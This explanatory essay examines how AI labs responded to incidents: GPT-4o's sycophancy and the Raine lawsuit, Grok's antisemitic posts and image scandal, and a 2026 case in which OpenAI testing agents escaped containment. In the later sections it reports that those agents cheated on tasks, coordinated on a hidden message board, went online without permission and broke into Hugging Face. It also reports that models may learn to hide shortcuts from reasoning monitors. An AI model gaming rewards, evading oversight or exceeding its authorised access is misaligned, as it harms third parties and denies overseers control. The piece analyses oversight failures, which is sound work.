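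OpenAI responded quickly when users complained over the weekend. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. That version was also too sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly described "the last couple of" updates that way. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

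OpenAI also promised to change how it approved launches. It would add sycophancy tests and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. Most importantly, it would treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good. This goes well beyond a narrow patch, because it changes how OpenAI decides to launch a model as well as the model itself. But it changed little about who could stop a release, since OpenAI would still decide whether a problem was serious enough to block one.

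### The Raine lawsuit and the end of GPT-4o

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, two weeks before the sycophantic update. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later talked to it about killing himself. It periodically suggested a crisis hotline, but also discouraged him from telling his family, and at the end it gave him practical instructions. His parents sued OpenAI on August 26 for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI denied ChatGPT had caused his death, arguing that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown serious risk factors for years before he used it.

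The rollback could not have helped Raine, because he used a version older than the update. After the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Two and a half years earlier, Microsoft had identified long conversations as the trigger for the Sydney persona in its Bing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's technology. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people went to hospital and three died. These cases cannot show how many of the crises would have happened anyway, but OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, not for such crises.

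OpenAI then made ChatGPT safer. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford who compared the two found GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. The company began scanning conversations for signs of suicide and self-harm, and offered to alert parents if their children seemed to be planning to hurt themselves. By January 2026, it was also using software in most of its markets to estimate which users were under 18.

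Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, had faced similar lawsuits since 2024, the first from the mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida. In November 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. This was a much more costly step, because those conversations were the company's main product.

OpenAI's safety changes soon began to drive users away, too. When GPT-5 came out, the company withdrew GPT-4o, but paying customers who missed its warmth objected, and OpenAI brought it back within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that OpenAI was under its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by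 the end of the year. Around the same time, Altman announced that the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues, so ChatGPT could be friendlier again.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, more than nine months after the rollback, but kept it available to outside developers. OpenAI (2026) gave commercial reasons for the timing, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day and that newer models now had the warmth people liked. It did not present the retirement as a safety measure. GPT-5 is good evidence that OpenAI learned something it could apply to a new model, as iterative deployment is meant to allow. The Code Orange memo makes it harder to believe that OpenAI would apply that lesson whenever it conflicted with growth.

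### Grok's "MechaHitler" posts

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs a chatbot called Grok that replies publicly to posts on Musk's social network, X. On July 8, 2025, a few days after Musk had announced a significant improvement, Grok began posting antisemitic replies, praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler", as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported. The episode lasted about 16 hours, according to Ticong (2025), in *Grok’s Meltdown*.

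xAI apologised and traced the behaviour to old instructions that an update had put back into Grok's system prompt. Its engineers removed and varied parts of the prompt to see which ones mattered. Willison (2025) reproduces the lines they blamed. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", another to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and a third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. So when a user posted something hateful, Grok tended to join in. xAI deleted the instructions. It called the episode an isolated incident and blamed the prompt rather than the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

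That explanation is probably right but incomplete. None of those lines mentions Jews or Hitler, and a model with firmer training might have been rude without producing Nazi rhetoric. Deleting the lines removed the trigger but left the model as easy to push into extreme output as before.

xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, on July 9, the day after the posts and before it had published its explanation. Within a week users noticed that Grok 4, when asked for its surname, sometimes answered "Hitler". xAI explained that the model had no surname, so it searched the web and found the jokes about MechaHitler. Gwern had described the same loop with Sydney, in which coverage of one failure becomes material for the next.

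Grok had already malfunctioned in May 2025, when it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation, and it promised to publish its prompts, review changes to them more carefully and monitor Grok around the clock. Less than two months later, in July, another bad change to the prompt reached the public. Around January 2026, people used Grok to turn photographs of real women, and some of children, into sexualised images. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. It blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes only after regulators in several countries had stepped in.

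The three Grok failures had different immediate causes. An unauthorised edit caused the first and outdated instructions the second, while in the third the image tool did what users asked. Fixing the system prompt in July could not have prevented the image scandal. If the three share a cause, it is more likely to be in how xAI decides that something is ready for the public, much as the missing bolts suggested that Boeing's problems went beyond its flight software. The two prompt failures are the best evidence for this, because the second got past the checks that xAI had promised after the first. The image scandal is weaker evidence, since xAI may have knowingly chosen a permissive product and misjudged the reaction. Unlike OpenAI, xAI has not published an account of who had doubts before a launch and why they were overruled.

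### When a quick repair is enough

One fair objection is that these were mostly faults in consumer products, which a company should fix quickly before moving on. Microsoft didn't need to stop building chatbots because one of them had declared its love for a journalist. OpenAI withdrew a bad update within four days of its full release, which is faster than recalls in most industries, and a long halt to its research would not have helped the people using ChatGPT at the time. Companies also can't give every odd reply the kind of investigation that follows a plane crash.

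For Bing this seems about right, apart from the ignored complaint in India. It works less well for GPT-4o, because the flattery looked like an embarrassment when OpenAI repaired it in April, and the company learned only later how many vulnerable people had been relying on the chatbot. A quick repair also doesn't rule out a slower investigation. OpenAI restored the old version first and explained its mistakes later that week, while xAI started selling a new model before it had explained what went wrong with the old one.

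The objection also depends on what a chatbot can do. Sydney told Lazar that it could hack him, but it had no way of doing so, which meant Microsoft could treat this as a problem of tone.

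## The 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

By July 2026 OpenAI had models that could carry out a threat like Sydney's. While the company was testing how well some of them could hack, its agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and into part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called this a "warning shot" for the company and for the world.

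OpenAI did not play the event down, though pessimists had expected a developer to do so. But it had tried a narrow patch before the break-in, and the patch had failed.

### A repair that failed within days

In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents, and saw agents accessing the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to agents taking a hacking test. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August.

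The agents carried on until July 4, when their activity crashed the internal service they had been misusing. The next day the security team took the service offline and revoked the agents' access, and by July 6 it had closed the routes it knew about. Testing resumed on July 7, and by July 8 the agents had found new ways to exchange messages and get online. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on July 19 and made its role public on July 21.

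The security team seems to have competently handled the holes it could see. But the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although colleagues had seen it more than five weeks earlier. The research model behind most of the break-in had also been in training while the message board and internet access existed. It may already have learned to look for such openings, and rebuilding one service could not undo that. Work continued because the people in charge thought they understood the danger, as with the bulletin to pilots after the first 737 MAX crash.

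Signs also appeared outside OpenAI. Its agents had hijacked Hugging Face accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May, according to researchers cited in CNA's *Exclusive-OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026).

### The warnings from staff

Some employees had been worried for months. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails in which two of them told top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The two employees said no extra security followed.

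OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the newspaper that the company takes all safety concerns seriously and has channels for reporting them. The employees spoke anonymously, but the reporters saw the emails, and OpenAI's own findings support the substance of the complaint. The company had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble but had not been running it on these tests. OpenAI says the version it was using by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

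The failure is harder to attribute to surprise because people inside the company had identified roughly the right gap and executives had put the schedule first. In October another safety employee resigned, saying that a fast-paced culture raised the risk of failures, according to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026).

### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

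The response after July 21 was much larger. OpenAI paused several kinds of work, which news coverage tended to run together.

| What OpenAI stopped | For how long |
|---|---|
| Research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools with internet access | From just after the incident until each kind of work met new security rules; much of it was still on hold in mid-August |
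| RL training on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| The largest planned RL run | Until August 28 |
| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved in September |

OpenAI also said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would extend its monitoring to all RL training and testing that involves tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the break-in. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. By November the company had also set up a way to halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

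OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitors. This is better evidence of commitment than a two-week pause, because the company has to keep supplying that computing power. However, managers could later reduce it without many outsiders noticing.

The pause had a second cause, so it doesn't clearly show how a lab responds to a warning shot. On August 7 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in a forthcoming model, Astra, which had played no part in the break-in. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing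 cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model's development because of its hacking ability.

OpenAI attributes the slowdown to both events, so outsiders can't tell how long it would have paused for the break-in alone. The halt to research runs is the exception, because it came right after the incident and before the announcement about Astra. The episode also suggests that a rule written in advance can slow a company down even without an accident.

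The slowdown was short, though. OpenAI published *Path to Astra* (2026) on September 1, six weeks after disclosing its part in the break-in. In it, the company confirmed the Critical rating, judged its safeguards good enough for release and said it planned to make the model, GPT-6 Astra, available soon.

### Whether OpenAI reached the cause

OpenAI looked for the cause in how it had trained and tested the models. The hacking test contained 898 tasks, and none of OpenAI's models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of them. These 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The agents rarely gave up, and many looked for the answers elsewhere.

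Training had probably encouraged this. One agent, tasked with recreating a piece of software, broke into the testing system, copied the original and received a high reward. OpenAI found that this kind of elaborate cheating became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged such rewards can reinforce the behaviour.

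Some of the agents' effort was also pointless. Most already had the answer they needed because they had worked out how to cheat. But they had read about a version of the test that also checked the method, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days to pass a check that OpenAI's version did not include.

OpenAI's new training therefore rewards models for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping. OpenAI is also building exercises that teach agents to distrust instructions from other agents that have no authority to give them. These changes go well beyond blocking the agents' routes to the internet. If they work, they should also prevent failures quite different from the one in July.

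OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the hacking test and put tempting but forbidden targets around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56 percent of the simulated runs. Astra never did, which was an impressive early result. But OpenAI had modelled this test on the incident it was trying not to repeat, and Kutasov and colleagues' work on blackmail showed that a good score on such a test can be a poor guide to behaviour in other situations. Sol had also played a smaller part in the break-in than the research model had.

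In a second test, which was less like the original failure, an automatic reviewer blocked one of Astra's actions during office work. Astra never tried to get around the block, which is somewhat better evidence that the training had changed more than the one behaviour.

On September 28 Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to the Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble sticking to tasks it had permission to do. Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had described Astra as its most aligned model to date.

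Trouble staying within authorised tasks is close to what went wrong in July, so the training had probably not removed the underlying tendency, or not reliably enough for the change to carry over to a new model, though OpenAI may simply have made its tests stricter.

The decision to shelve the model still counts in OpenAI's favour. In April 2025 it had released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite some testers' doubts. In September 2026 it gave up a planned release because of its models' behaviour, when it was already losing weeks of research. The gap was fairly short, as GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published that month, said the company's stricter requirements were slowing releases.

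Mowshowitz has reported that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, expects companies to fix problems like these without solving the underlying one. The Astra models fit that forecast so far. OpenAI has made real efforts to change its training, but the evidence that it has succeeded comes mostly from its own tests, and one model in the series failed them.

Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, has also cautioned that later warnings may be less clear than this one. The agents in July wrote their plans on a shared board and often reasoned openly about whether they were breaking the rules, and investigators could read both afterwards. If a company trains its models to behave better and gives them less opportunity to communicate, it may get fewer warnings, either because the danger has shrunk or because the models have become better at hiding it.

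### The argument for better containment

On a more relaxed view, this was mainly a security failure. OpenAI had removed safeguards to measure how well its models could hack, then told them to hack, gave them tasks that might have no solution and ran them in an environment with undiscovered flaws. Alabama's attorney general called the break-in an "AI lab leak" (The Irish Times, *Report finds 700 ‘rogue’ OpenAI agents worked together on hack*, 2026), and the usual response to a lab leak is to improve the lab's safety.

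OpenAI has evidence for part of this. It reran the hacking test with the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT, and found that they could reduce its models' tendency to attack the surrounding systems more than a hundredfold. The automatic reviewer in its products would also have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. If so, customers never faced the same risk as Hugging Face, and extending those protections to internal research would be a sensible fix.

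OpenAI has been wrong about containing the agents before. It had tested the isolated environment, but the agents got out, and they got out again after the repairs of early July. OpenAI had also already studied the incident when it checked what its monitoring would have caught, so it knew what to look for. The monitoring relies heavily on models writing down what they are doing, and Google has found that accidentally penalising a model for shortcuts in its written reasoning can teach it to stop mentioning them.

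Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who runs the AI Futures Project, told The New York Times that the company had weak controls and had trained its models carelessly enough that they were inclined to do such things. He did not think other AI companies were much better. This account comes from 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the newspaper's report.

This account seems the most plausible. Better containment would probably have prevented the July break-in, and companies can install it faster than they can learn to train trustworthy models. But containment has to improve as quickly as the models do. OpenAI accepts this, at least in principle, and says its monitoring cannot replace good alignment as models become more capable.

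### Who can stop the work now

The 30-minute rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep a test running. On June 27, the on-call staff reviewed an alert and judged that it did not require stopping the test, which continued. Under the new rule, the most serious alerts lead to a pause unless someone can show that nothing is wrong. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. These changes are substantial, but everyone involved in these decisions still works for OpenAI.

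In late September OpenAI proposed going further. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any RL run on their most capable models. OpenAI says it is still building towards full safety cases, the detailed arguments used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

A few days later, OpenAI fired three safety employees, two of whom had helped investigate the break-in. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the outside groups that OpenAI had allowed to examine its records. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he wrote that the company told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI said that all three had repeatedly broken rules on sensitive information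 and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. Outsiders cannot easily determine which account is right. But even if OpenAI's is, the firings may discourage other employees from speaking up when they see something odd in the logs.

Another of the three, Mikita Balesni, feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to cut ties with METR. Instead, on November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other outside assessors, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run to date, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

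On September 12, Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the programme's terms did not meet that commitment. For example, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Many safety researchers agreed that the programme fell far short, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce's pilot will last only six weeks (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

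The assessors' ability to embarrass OpenAI has some value, but OpenAI still decides whether to train or release a model. Unlike the inspectors who helped close the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, the assessors are not backed by a regulator that can order a shutdown.

### Rivals and governments

In the weeks after the break-in, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Sharing this problem could make it easier for the labs to slow down together. In a July open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", over a thousand employees of leading AI companies urged a similar slowdown so that safety work could catch up.

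Individual labs' promises to pause have been fragile. In February 2026, five months before the break-in, Anthropic retreated from its safety framework's commitment to pause if its safeguards were not ready. OpenAI kept to its framework in August, but OpenAI wrote that framework, decides when a model has met the conditions, and is now revising it.

OpenAI agrees that companies will find it hard to slow down on their own. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that pacing will take collective action by the labs and government measures that change their incentives. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, were less patient in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30. They proposed shared safety standards but also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and praised competition for driving progress.

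Competition can help as well. Altman made his promise about outside evaluators after Anthropic made a similar one. But promises are easy to match, and OpenAI offered less once it had to write the terms.

State governments were the first to act. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents. When The New York Times reported the ignored warnings, Marcus (2026) predicted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* that the story would become the main exhibit in any lawsuit. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued seven weeks later, on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The emails could matter a great deal to that claim. A large penalty would also give other labs a financial reason to listen to their own staff, which voluntary frameworks don't provide.

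The federal government has so far relied on companies' agreement. On December 3 the White House said that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work before the standards are settled.
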